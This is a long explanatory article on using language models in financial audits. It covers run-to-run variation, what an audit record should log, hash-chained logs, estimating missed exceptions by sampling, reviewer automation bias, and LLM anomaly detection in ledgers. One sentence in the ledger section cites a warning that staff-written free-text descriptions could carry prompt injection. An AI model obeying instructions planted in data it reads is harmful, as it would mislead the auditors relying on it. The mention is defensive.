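Batch invariance lengthened Suzuki's test on Gemma by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes. That would hardly matter to an audit firm with its own server, since a full run of 776 assessments cost less than a dollar of GPU time at Suzuki's discounted rate. The slowdown matters more to providers with many customers. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for eleven requests. When one request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second.

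Newer methods reduce this slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server work at full speed, then recheck tokens only for requests that need to be repeatable, and redo any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that keeps the size of its calculations fixed and handles 15% to 324% more work than one with batch invariance.

Running a server in deterministic mode does not guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of two popular server programs, each in two configurations. It compared the models' token scores bit for bit while varying the batches, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier work. Three of the four configurations passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed in every category on Gemma 3 4B. A difference in scores often leaves the answer unchanged, but a firm would have to test its own combination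 of model, software and settings to know whether it does.

After reading that paper, Suzuki lowered the limit on how much prompt text the server reads in one step. The results stayed the same when the server handled one item at a time, but with eight items at once, the output changed on 122 of 776 assessments in one run and 114 in another.

Hardware also affects the results. Suzuki moved the pipeline to a different GPU model, keeping the software and settings the same, and the label changed on 34 of the 776 assessments. Some of these changes began when the pipeline selected different passages, but in 30 cases the model had received exactly the same prompt. Two machines with the new GPU model produced identical results. A firm that replaces its hardware should therefore expect some different answers, even though each machine gives repeatable results.

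### Which fields a record needs

These results show what a reviewer would need in order to explain a changed answer, beyond the minimum in the UK regulator's guidance.

The record should name the route as well as the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 varied more through one route than through the other. It should also give both the identifier that the firm requested and the version that the provider returned. Suzuki had planned to include Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by 13 October one of Google's two routes was answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The provider's reply named the new version, but a firm that logged only its requests would have missed the switch.

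The record should include the date and time because labels can change overnight even when the identifier stays the same. It should also include the setting values the firm requested and those the provider accepted, and note any settings documented as ignored. A firm that runs its own model should add the GPU model, the server software and driver versions, and the batching and prompt size settings.

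The record should include the extracted text and the name and version of the software that extracted it. If a tool selects passages, the record should show which ones it passed to the model. It should also include the full output of every run, with the quotations, because the quotations changed more often than the labels.

The record should also include failed requests. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had first concluded that two model families could not be reached. On review, the most likely cause was a 60-second limit in Sarkar's own software, which logged slow answers as connection failures. If an audit record showed only exceptions, an invoice whose request failed could look like an invoice with no exception.

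Software can collect most of this automatically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety analysis tool that writes two files. One, the run manifest, records what applies to the whole run, such as the tool and model versions, the settings, and hashes of the input files. The other gets a new line for each model call, with the time, the length of the prompt and answer, and any error. The auditor then only has to add the review and the decision.

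### A filled-in record

The following record covers the £18,400 invoice from the earlier example. All names and values are invented, and the hashes are shortened. The firm had decided in advance to run each request three times and to send any disagreement to a reviewer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and test | Supplier invoice 4471; two approvals required above £10,000 |
| Source file | invoice-4471.pdf, a scan; hash 9f2c…e41b |
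| Extraction | ScanText 5.2, 4 November 2026, 09:58; text saved in full; hash 51d0…7a3c |
| Model requested | example-model-4 |
| Version returned | example-model-4, release of 3 September 2026 |
| Route | Cloud platform, UK region, the firm's own account |
| Date and time of runs | 4 November 2026, 10:02 to 10:04 |
| Settings requested | Temperature 0, seed 0, fixed answer format, default reasoning |
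| Settings accepted | Seed, answer format and reasoning; provider rejected temperature, so default sampling applied |
| Prompt | Saved in full (below); hash c8e7…02f6 |
| Tools and calls | Staff directory; one call in each run. Sent: "J. Mercer". Returned: "Operations manager" |
| Run 1, raw output | Amount: £1,840. Approvers: J. Mercer. Label: No exception. Quote: "Total due £1,840". Comment: Below the limit. |
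| Run 2, raw output | Amount: £1,840. Approvers: J. Mercer. Label: Cannot determine. Quote: "46 valves at £400". Comment: 46 × £400 is £18,400, which does not match the total. |
| Run 3, raw output | Amount: £1,840. Approvers: J. Mercer. Label: No exception. Quote: "Total due £1,840". Comment: One approval is enough. |
| Failed requests | None |
| Reviewer | A. Shah, 4 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Reviewer's check | Compared the extracted text with the scan. The scan shows a total of £18,400 and one approval. |
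| Decision | Exception. Extraction error reported to the team that maintains the tool; other scans from the same batch to go through extraction again. |

The full prompt was:

> An invoice above £10,000 needs approval from two different managers. Use the staff directory to check that each approver is a manager. From the document text, give the amount, the approvers, a label (Exception, No exception or Cannot determine), the line that supports the label, and a one-sentence comment. Document text: Invoice 4471. Harlow Fittings Ltd. 12 March 2026. 46 valves at £400. Total due £1,840. Approved: J. Mercer.

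Two of the three runs missed the exception. A majority vote or a file that kept only the last run would have hidden it. The reviewer checked the scan because the runs disagreed, and the error was easy to see there. If the invoice had shown only a total, all three runs would probably have given the same wrong answer.

### Storing hashes or the full text

Audit evidence often contains confidential information, so a firm may prefer to store hashes of prompts and answers rather than the text. Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores hashes by default and saves the full text only if the user asks. They argue that the hashes prove what the tool sent and received.

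A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is the one the tool sent, but nobody can recover the prompt from the hash. If the firm in the example had kept only the hash of the extracted text, a reviewer could not have seen that the text contained £1,840. Extracting the text again might produce the right amount and a different hash, so the reviewer would know that something had changed but not what.

Hashing also hides short, predictable text poorly. If a log stores the hash of each label separately, anyone can compute the hashes of the three possible labels and see which one matches.

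Storing only hashes of the outputs is safer when the pipeline is repeatable. If the firm still has the input files, the software and the same kind of hardware, it can produce the answer again and compare the hashes. A firm usually could not do this with the commercial deployments in Suzuki's study, so evidence that supports a finding should stay in the audit file as full text.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, suggest keeping both a widely accessible log and full records that fewer people can open. The log holds hashes and redacted summaries and points to the full records. An audit firm could keep the log centrally and the full text in each client's file.

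They also link the log entries in a chain, so that later changes become visible. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes run 2 from Cannot determine to No exception, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The firm can guard against this by regularly sending the newest hash to someone outside the team or to an independent timestamping service.

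A chain protects only what enters the log, so it cannot reveal a run that an auditor made in a separate chat window and did not record. Ojewale and colleagues also log human decisions, with the person responsible, the reason and the scope. Such an entry shows that A. Shah approved the finding at 14:20, but not how carefully Shah looked at the scan.

### When the provider withdraws the model

Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar measured how consistently eight commercial models described the structure of prompts. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of them, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. But Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still recalculate the results, correct mistakes in the analysis and compare the answers with known correct ones. In that comparison, the more consistent of two Mistral models was the less accurate.

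Audit records must be kept for much longer than ten weeks. In Suzuki's field, manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years, or fifteen for implanted devices. A firm that runs an open-weight model can archive the model, the server software and the drivers with its records, but customers of a commercial service have no copy of the model to archive. Suitable hardware for an archived model may eventually become hard to find, in which case Suzuki suggests rerunning the stored work on new hardware and listing every assessment that changes.

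After a withdrawal, a complete record can still show what the firm sent and received, and when, and what the reviewer decided. The firm's own log cannot prove that the answer came from the named model, because the firm could have written any text there. An outside timestamp would at least show that the entry existed by a certain date. Sarkar points out that customers cannot verify which model answered them even while the service is running.

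Once the old model is no longer available, nobody can measure how often it makes mistakes on new test items or check whether it would have given a different answer on another run. Results from testing its successor would apply only to the successor. Tests that the firm ran at the time are still useful if they covered the same version, route and settings.

Anyone with the scan and the approval rule can still confirm the exception on the £18,400 invoice. But if the model also passed 6,000 invoices that nobody read, the record of its answers does not show how many exceptions it missed. The firm would have to check a sample of those invoices by hand or rely on tests run before the withdrawal.

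## A screening study and how to estimate what a model missed

Running a model again can give a very poor estimate of how many exceptions it missed among invoices that nobody read. In an August 2026 study, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig gave GPT-5.4 the same 1,131 research records twice, with the same prompt. The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records, but both rejected at least 40 records that belonged in the review.

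### How the study worked

The researchers, psychologists at the University of Würzburg, were reviewing studies of what gaze means between people. Such a review begins with a database search that returns many irrelevant records. Screeners compare each title and abstract with written criteria, and only the records they keep are read in full. Their search returned 5,291 records. The review lead rejected 4,160 by title alone, and the other 1,131 became the test material.

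A tool that selects contracts or invoices for an auditor does a similar job, and its wrong rejections are just as likely to go unnoticed. At least 28% of the 1,131 records were eligible for the review, but exceptions in an audit are often much rarer, which makes the missed ones harder to count.

The review lead screened all 1,131 records, and four trained students divided the same records among themselves. The researchers then made seven complete runs with ChatGPT and Gemini models through the ordinary web interfaces. The people and models used the same criteria and were told to keep any unclear record. For the two matching GPT-5.4 runs, made on consecutive days, the researchers uploaded the records in files of about 100 and started a new conversation for each file.

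To determine which records were eligible, the lead read the full text of every available record that at least one of four screenings had kept. The four screenings were the lead's own, the students', the first GPT-5.4 run and a Gemini 3 run. Of the 859 texts, 316 were eligible. Nobody read the full texts of the 209 records that all four screenings had rejected, so the study's counts of missed records are minimums. A later run kept 13 of those 209, and the researchers looked at these again and could not rule out two.

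Recall is the share of eligible records that a screening keeps. GPT-5.4 kept 261 of the 316 eligible records on the first run and 262 on the second, a recall of about 83% each time. The lead kept 262 and the students 260. By this measure the model did as well as the people, and each of the four screenings missed about one eligible record in six.

### What the overlap suggests, and what the runs missed

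The two GPT-5.4 runs kept almost the same number of eligible records, but some of the records differed. Both runs kept 247, the first kept another 14, the second kept a different 15, and both missed 40.

An auditor in this position would know the first three numbers, after checking everything the runs selected, but not the 40. If the runs erred independently, the auditor could estimate it. The second run would then miss the same proportion of eligible records whether or not the first run had kept them. Among those the first run kept, the second missed 14 and kept 247. Among those the first run missed, the second kept 15 and missed an unknown number *x*. Setting the two ratios equal gives

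x / 15 = 14 / 247, so x = 14 × 15 / 247 ≈ 0.85

Together the runs missed at least 40 records, so their combined recall was at most 87%. The auditor would conclude that they had missed about one record and that their combined recall was above 99%.

The calculation fails because the runs' errors were not independent. If the model misclassifies an abstract once, it will probably do so again with the same prompt. Repeating the run mainly reveals the items that the model classifies inconsistently. The 91.7% agreement rate makes this problem harder to see, because it counts every shared miss as an agreement.

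Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and related methods can work for documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports good results in simulations, but these used a sampling strategy designed for the purpose.

The published totals allow the same calculation for other pairs of screenings:

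| Pair | Kept by both | Kept by one only | Estimated missed by both | Known missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 247 | 14 and 15 | 0.9 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 210 | 51 and 34 | 8.3 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 and the students | 225 | 36 and 35 | 5.6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 and the review lead | 216 | 45 and 46 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Review lead and the students | 212 | 50 and 48 | 11.3 | 6 |

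A person or a different model caught many records that a second GPT-5.4 run missed. But the estimate was still far too low for two of those pairs, so an auditor could not have trusted it. The good results for pairs that include the lead need some caution, because the lead made the final eligibility decisions. A record that both the lead and the students missed could be found only if one of the two models had kept it, so the true number may be higher than six.

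### Agreement between different models

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) separates the errors that two reviewers would share by chance from those they share because they make similar mistakes. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

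Each GPT-5.4 run missed about 17% of the eligible records. If the two runs' misses were independent, about 3% of the records, or nine, would be missed by both. The actual share was 12.7%, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 between the runs' misses. For the lead and the students, who had similar error rates, the correlation was about −0.08.

Using models from different developers lowers the correlation, but perhaps not by enough. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly.

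Voting among many models has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

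A model's answers can also be very consistent and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students asked GPT-4.1, an older model, difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

An auditor can find some shared errors without an answer key by checking whether a model contradicts itself. For example, the auditor could ask separately whether an invoice has two approvals and whether it lacks a second one. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It would not expose the invoice misread as £1,840, because a model can be consistent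 about a wrong amount.

### Sampling the rejected items

A more dependable method is to draw a random sample from the items the model rejected and have a person judge them without seeing the model's answers. This works even if the model's errors are highly correlated, because the sample is random.

In the screening study, both GPT-5.4 runs rejected 583 records, including the 40 known misses. A random sample of 60 of the 583 rejected records would contain about four eligible ones on average, and only about one such sample in a hundred would contain none. Reading 60 papers would therefore almost certainly have revealed the problem.

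A sample with no misses does not prove that there are none. Suppose a share *p* of the rejected items are misses. Each random draw avoids them with probability 1 − p, so *n* draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For *n* = 60, the limit is about 4.9%. If the true share of misses were higher, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

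A limit of 4.9% can still allow many misses. Suppose a tool checks 6,000 invoices for missing approvals, selects 200 and rejects the other 5,800. The table shows roughly how many exceptions could remain after a clean sample, for this population and a larger one.

| Clean sample | Upper limit | Possible misses in 5,800 rejected items | Possible misses in 100,000 rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 280 | 4,900 |
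| 150 | 2.0% | 115 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 58 | 990 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 29 | 500 |

Suppose also that 40 of the 200 selected invoices are real exceptions. With 280 more among the rejected invoices, recall would be only 12.5%. To support a claim that recall is at least 80%, the team would have to show that the tool missed no more than 10 exceptions. By the same formula, that would take more than 1,700 clean invoices.

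The team can often reduce this number by using other evidence. If bank records show that 5,000 of the rejected invoices were for less than £10,000, the approval rule does not apply to them. A clean sample of 60 from the other 800 would leave at most about 39 misses. The bank records would also show that the company paid £18,400 for the invoice the tool read as £1,840. But a sample of this size would probably miss a single document that someone has tampered with.

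If the reviewer finds one miss among the 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%, and the team should look for the cause. It should not keep drawing new samples until one has no misses, because this creates the same bias as repeating a run until the answer is convenient. If 5% of the rejected items are misses, there is a 21% chance that at least one of five samples of 60 will contain none. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this bias in legal work, where reviewers may adjust the software after a failed test and test again until it passes.

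### Estimating recall from two samples

US lawyers have long faced this problem, because parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read in full. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) sets out a method for an antitrust case over peanut farming. The party takes 300 random documents from those its review selected and up to 2,500 from those it rejected. It mixes the two samples, and an expert judges every document without knowing which group it came from. The estimates are then

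found = selected documents × share relevant in their sample

missed = rejected documents × share relevant in their sample

recall = found / (found + missed)

Suppose a tool selects 1,000 invoices and rejects 9,000. The expert reviews a sample of 300 selected invoices and confirms exceptions in 240, which suggests 800 among all those selected. The expert also reviews a sample of 2,500 rejected invoices and finds 25 exceptions, which suggests 90 among all those rejected. Estimated recall is 800 / 890, or about 90%.

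The court regarded recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but did not treat the figure as decisive. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or repeated what others contained. An auditor would need to do the same, since one missed exception worth £2 million can matter more than 50 small ones.

The court's method applies to manual review as well as software. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) likewise defines recall over the entire collection, whatever technology the reviewers used. In an audit, the rejected group should therefore include invoices that never reached the model, such as files that failed to open. A sample of only the tool's completed answers would omit them.

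Standard sample sizes can also mislead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a fixation among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. If a review rejected 100,000 documents, that margin equals 2,000 documents, which may be more than the number of relevant documents the review found.

### Test sets with known answers

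When exceptions are rare, even a large random sample may contain only a few. A firm can avoid this by using a test set that contains as many known exceptions as it needs, like the 200 invoices in the earlier example. If the tool finds 45 of the 50 exceptions in that set, its recall on the set is 90%.

That average can hide poor recall on one type of item. The tool might find all 30 exceptions on typed invoices but only 15 of the 20 on scans, a recall of 75%. If four fifths of a client's exceptions are on scans, the tool's recall for that client would be about 80%, not 90%. The firm should report an error rate for each type of item, along with the number tested. Even when the tool finds all 30 exceptions of one type, the upper limit on the share it misses is 9.5%. The firm also cannot use the set to estimate error rates for types it does not contain, such as invoices in another language.

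Differences between types can be very large. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 assign 20 labels to 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines. They scored its labels against people's using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of assigned labels that were right. The average was 0.47, but individual labels ranged from 0.13 to 0.81. Scores for the rare labels are less certain. The task was also more subjective than most audit tests.

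The correct answers should come from people who have not seen the model's answers. One person is often not enough. In the screening study, the lead and the students each missed about one in six of the 316 eligible records, but together they kept 310. A firm could have two people judge each test item separately and then settle their disagreements.

The firm should also keep the test items separate from those it uses to improve the prompt, or the results will look too good. Figalová and colleagues tried their prompt on 28 records, but only to check that the model processed every record and answered in the right format. They later repeated the analysis without those records, and recall changed by less than one percentage point.

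### Testing again after a change

Results from a test set apply to the model and workflow that the firm tested. In the screening study, recall was 77.2% with Gemini 3 and 83.9% with Gemini 3.1 on the same files of about 100 records. The newer model also kept fewer records, so the change was an improvement. With GPT-5.4, recall was 82.6% when the researchers uploaded the separate files but 66.8% when they uploaded all 1,131 records at once. The researchers did not vary one factor at a time, so the study cannot prove that file size caused the fall, but a firm would still have good reason to test again after changing its model or procedure.

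CalCPA advises auditors to follow suppliers' release notes and check for version changes before each audit cycle. Rerunning part of the test set during the audit can reveal unannounced changes.

The firm should compare old and new results item by item. The two runs in the screening study had nearly identical totals, 261 and 262, but 29 eligible records appeared in only one run. Some of these differences arise even when nothing has changed, for the reasons described earlier. If the firm has run the old version several times, it will know how much variation to expect and can look for exceptions that the old version found reliably and the new one misses.

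### Why the reviewer should not see the model's answer

A sample or test set is only as reliable as the human judgements behind it, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. In an audit, errors of commission would often lead to false findings, and errors of omission to hidden exceptions.

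Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The researchers made up the suggestions and deliberately included many errors, so a real product might have a different effect.

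In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. When the work deserved 8, both groups corrected only part of the error, and the remaining gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the work deserved 2, the label made no clear difference. Hiding the source of an answer would therefore not be enough, because teachers also left part of the error in place when they thought it was a colleague's.

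The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Auditors may likewise be less likely to challenge an answer if they have to find and open the original scan to do it.

This tendency can distort the model's measured accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues repeated their labelling task with people who could see GPT-4's suggestions. Measured against these people's labels, the same GPT-4 output scored 0.79 instead of 0.47, because the people had moved towards its answers. The labellers were paid online workers, and specialists might have been less influenced.

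Some experts instead give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did this with AI predictions, and that on average they performed no better when they saw the predictions. Yamoah (2026) reports that experienced auditors can react against advice supported by AI. Direct evidence on auditors is still limited, but Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on the question in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

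Blind review avoids both mistakes while the reviewer forms a judgement. A reviewer who knows that the model rejected every item in the sample is not blind to its answers, and the court's method solves this by mixing in items the model selected. For invoices, the reviewer should also work from the original document rather than the extracted text.

The reviewer can record a decision before seeing the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, used this order, and the later comparison revealed several cases that people had missed and the model had labelled correctly. An audit team could likewise have a second person settle each disagreement, and keep both original answers in the file so that a later reader can see who changed their mind and why.

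## Searching ledgers for unusual entries

A search for fraud in a ledger rarely gives a clear answer, because a fraudulent entry can look ordinary and most unusual entries are legitimate. By contrast, a reviewer can settle whether an invoice has two approvals by reading it.

A company records each transaction as a journal entry, in which the debits to some accounts equal the credits to others. For the £18,400 invoice, a bookkeeper might debit the repairs expense account and credit the account for money owed to suppliers. Most entries follow from an event outside the accounts department, but a person with enough authority can post one that does not. Suppose a finance director moves £2 million of repair costs into the buildings account on the last day of the year. The entry balances, and reported profit before tax rises by about £2 million.

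Auditors call this management override of controls. Under the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), they must test journal entries however low they judge the risk of override to be. They must also ask finance staff about unusual activity, select entries made at the end of the period, and obtain evidence that the population of journal entries is complete. The revised standard and the new edition of the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240* both apply to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, but the duty to test journals predates them.

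*Audit Focus* (2025), by staff at the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, lists typical marks of fraudulent entries. These include seldom-used accounts, people who do not normally post entries, round numbers, missing account numbers, and late entries with little or no description. A search cannot find entries that are missing from the file, yet the staff still find many audits in which nobody tested whether the list of entries was complete. Auditors can test this by adding the year's entries to each account's opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance.

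### The FRC's example

In the FRC's 2025 example, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to find potentially fraudulent journal entries at a listed retailer. An anomaly model in the tool scores each entry by how unusual it is compared with the rest of the ledger. The model could be a statistical method that needs no training or a neural network trained on the retailer's own data. In both cases, the tool shows which features of an entry, such as its amount or time, contributed most to the score, so the auditor knows what to investigate.

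The firm keeps its fixed rules as well, because an anomaly model can overlook something improper that happens often. If staff post to an odd pair of accounts every week, a rule listing the pairs that the firm's specialists consider unusual would still catch those entries.

Each rule gives a pass or fail, while the model gives a score on a scale, so the firm has to decide how much each counts and above what total an auditor must follow up. The FRC gives no figures, but suppose a failed rule adds 30 points, the model adds up to 60, and the threshold is 50. An entry that fails one rule and gets 15 points from the model totals 45, so nobody has to look at it. A reviewer would need the weights and the threshold to understand why.

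Some of the entries the tool flags have amounts that are uncommon for their description and posting time. The audit team checks the amounts and finds them correct, but the firm's method also requires the team to understand why it was reasonable for the model to treat these entries as unusual. The team therefore looks at unflagged entries with the same description and similar posting times, and finds that their descriptions are wrong.

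For example, suppose 200 entries posted at about 11 p.m. have the description "customer refund". Ten are for around £40 and 190 are for around £6,000. The model flags the ten because they differ from the majority. But those ten are real refunds, and the other 190 are mislabelled transfers of card takings. An auditor who checked only the flagged entries would record ten false alarms and miss the 190 errors.

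In the FRC's example, the wrongly described transactions are genuine. The team documents why it concluded that none is fraudulent and why it believes the problem is limited to those entries. False alarms can reveal a systematic fault in a tool or its data. When several transactions are flagged for the same reason and all prove sound, the auditor should examine the entries that made them look unusual. This works only if the fault produces a flag. If all 200 entries had been wrongly described transfers of similar size, none would have stood out.

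### What fills the top of the list

An auditor can follow up only a few entries, so the kinds of problem among them matter. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tests nine conventional anomaly detectors on four real ledgers with five types of anomaly inserted. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their 100 top-ranked postings. But at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one type, postings to an account that nobody had used before. An auditor who reviewed all 100 would have learned almost nothing about extreme amounts or unusual pairs of accounts.

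The researchers also used a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries with eight types of anomaly. For five of the detectors, at least 96 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate ones that touched rarely used accounts. One anomaly type consisted of 20 entries that each settled an unrelated transaction. The detector that found the most anomalies in its top 1,000 ranked the first of these 20 at position 4,641. A simple check that compared each settlement entry with the transaction it was recorded as settling put all 20 in the top 1,000. The detectors had missed them because they scored each ledger line separately.

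In a simulation on the synthetic ledger, the researchers retrained a model on an auditor's verdicts after every 25 reviews. Retraining raised the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. As with invoices, a firm that tests such a tool should therefore report the results for each type.

### Language models as anomaly detectors

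In *AuditCopilot* (December 2025), Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave ledger entries to language models and asked for a verdict and a short explanation. One test used 5,000 synthetic entries, including 50 anomalies. They compared the models with standard audit rules and with Isolation Forest, a conventional method that splits the data at random and treats entries that are quickly separated from the rest as unusual.

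| Method | Anomalies found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rules | 50 | 0 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 0 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 2 | 12 | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 0 | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 11 | 78 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 0 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 49 | 1 | 685 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 1 | 711 | 6% |

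The last column comes from the paper's raw counts. The paper reports a precision of 0.53 for the rules, apparently because it averages precision for anomalies with precision for normal entries. An auditor who read 0.53 as the share of correct flags would expect about half of the 992 flagged entries to be real anomalies, but only 50 were.

Mistral 8B reduced the review to 60 entries but missed two unusual ones. However, three of the six language models raised more false alarms than Isolation Forest, so the result depends heavily on the model.

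The prompt also limits what this test can show. It gave the models five warning flags, such as weekend posting or a high cash amount, and told them to report an anomaly only if two or more applied. A short program could apply that rule exactly. The models all received the same rule but flagged from 60 to 760 entries, so some of them must have applied it wrongly. Gronewald and colleagues left similar flags out of their own tests because most of the anomalies in their synthetic ledger had been placed among entries that the rules select, so the flags would have revealed part of the answer.

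The second test used 5,000 transactions from a real, anonymised ledger. Nobody knew which were fraudulent, so the researchers used audit rules to label 329 as anomalies. These labels cannot show that a model is better than the rules, because any suspicious entry that the model flags and the rules miss counts as a false alarm.

The prompt for this ledger included statistics about the whole population and the Isolation Forest result for each transaction. With both, Gemma 7B found 256 of the 329 anomalies with 32 false alarms. Without the Isolation Forest result, its false alarms rose to nearly 2,000. Removing the statistics as well raised Gemma 2B's misses from 6 to 306. A model given one entry at a time needs this information to identify unusual entries, so the audit file should include it. Kadir and colleagues also warn of prompt injection through free-text fields, since the company's own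 staff write the ledger descriptions.

### Finding an error and explaining it

In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (June 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which were already old models by then, on finished financial statements. They collected 371 statements from large US companies and had GPT-4 write transactions that added up to the figures, then insert errors such as a missing row, a wrong number or an item in the wrong category.

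Both models correctly judged every sampled statement as right or wrong. On statements with a single error, GPT-4 identified the type of error in 90% of cases and the affected row in 74%. The right accounting standard ranked first in only 26% of cases and in the top five in 52%. GPT-4 passed every stage of the audit in 4% of cases.

Detection was easier partly because the transactions accounted for every figure, so any mismatch showed that something was wrong. To explain the error, the model had to work out which row was at fault and why. The statement didn't include the right standard, so a separate search program looked it up in a database, and some of the failures may have come from that program. The 4% is also a harsh measure, because it required an almost word-for-word match with the corrected statement.

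Newer models were still unreliable at detecting errors in a harder test. *FinVerBench* (Panda, May 2026) tested fourteen models on 105 sets of company accounts, without the underlying transactions. Of these sets, 43 were clean and 62 contained an error. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported an error in every clean set.

The models' arithmetic was often right. Panda examined 41 false alarms from an older model, GPT-4.1, and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless differences. In Cisco's accounts, for example, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts had left out the other current assets. The prompt encouraged this mistake by listing sums to check without warning that some rows might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not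 test it across the models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. These false alarms suggest that auditors should tell the model whether the data are complete.

Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes in the same test, but some of the inserted errors were easy to spot because they had decimals in a column of whole numbers. After Panda rounded them, the model found 79%.

### Ten runs of the same analysis

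An auditor can have a model write a program that searches the ledger, instead of asking it for a verdict on each entry. The program will normally give the same result each time it runs, but the model may write a different program if asked again.

Cui and Alexander (2026) measured this in February in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, using 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. They asked six models to combine twelve yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, fit a regression line, and draw a chart. They ran each model ten times at each of four temperature settings with each of two ways of prompting, for 480 attempts.

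- **Completion** was whether the program ran and produced the expected files. It was usually higher when the model wrote one program for the whole task than when it wrote a separate program for each step. Gemini Flash 3 always completed the task in one program and never in separate steps, because its second program always looked for a file in the wrong place.
- **Validity** was whether the files had the right columns, types of data and ranges of values. It was high for almost every combination.
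- **Consistency** was the share of runs that matched the most common result for the same combination. It varied, even at temperature 0.

Two programs could therefore both run without errors and produce valid files containing different numbers. Like a human analyst, most runs found no significant link between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

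Most of the differences arose while the programs prepared the data. Some programs left out a file or read the years differently. Others treated missing department names differently, or sorted tied records in another order and so counted a different appointment as someone's first. The instructions had left these choices open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst often do.

### A live answer or a saved program

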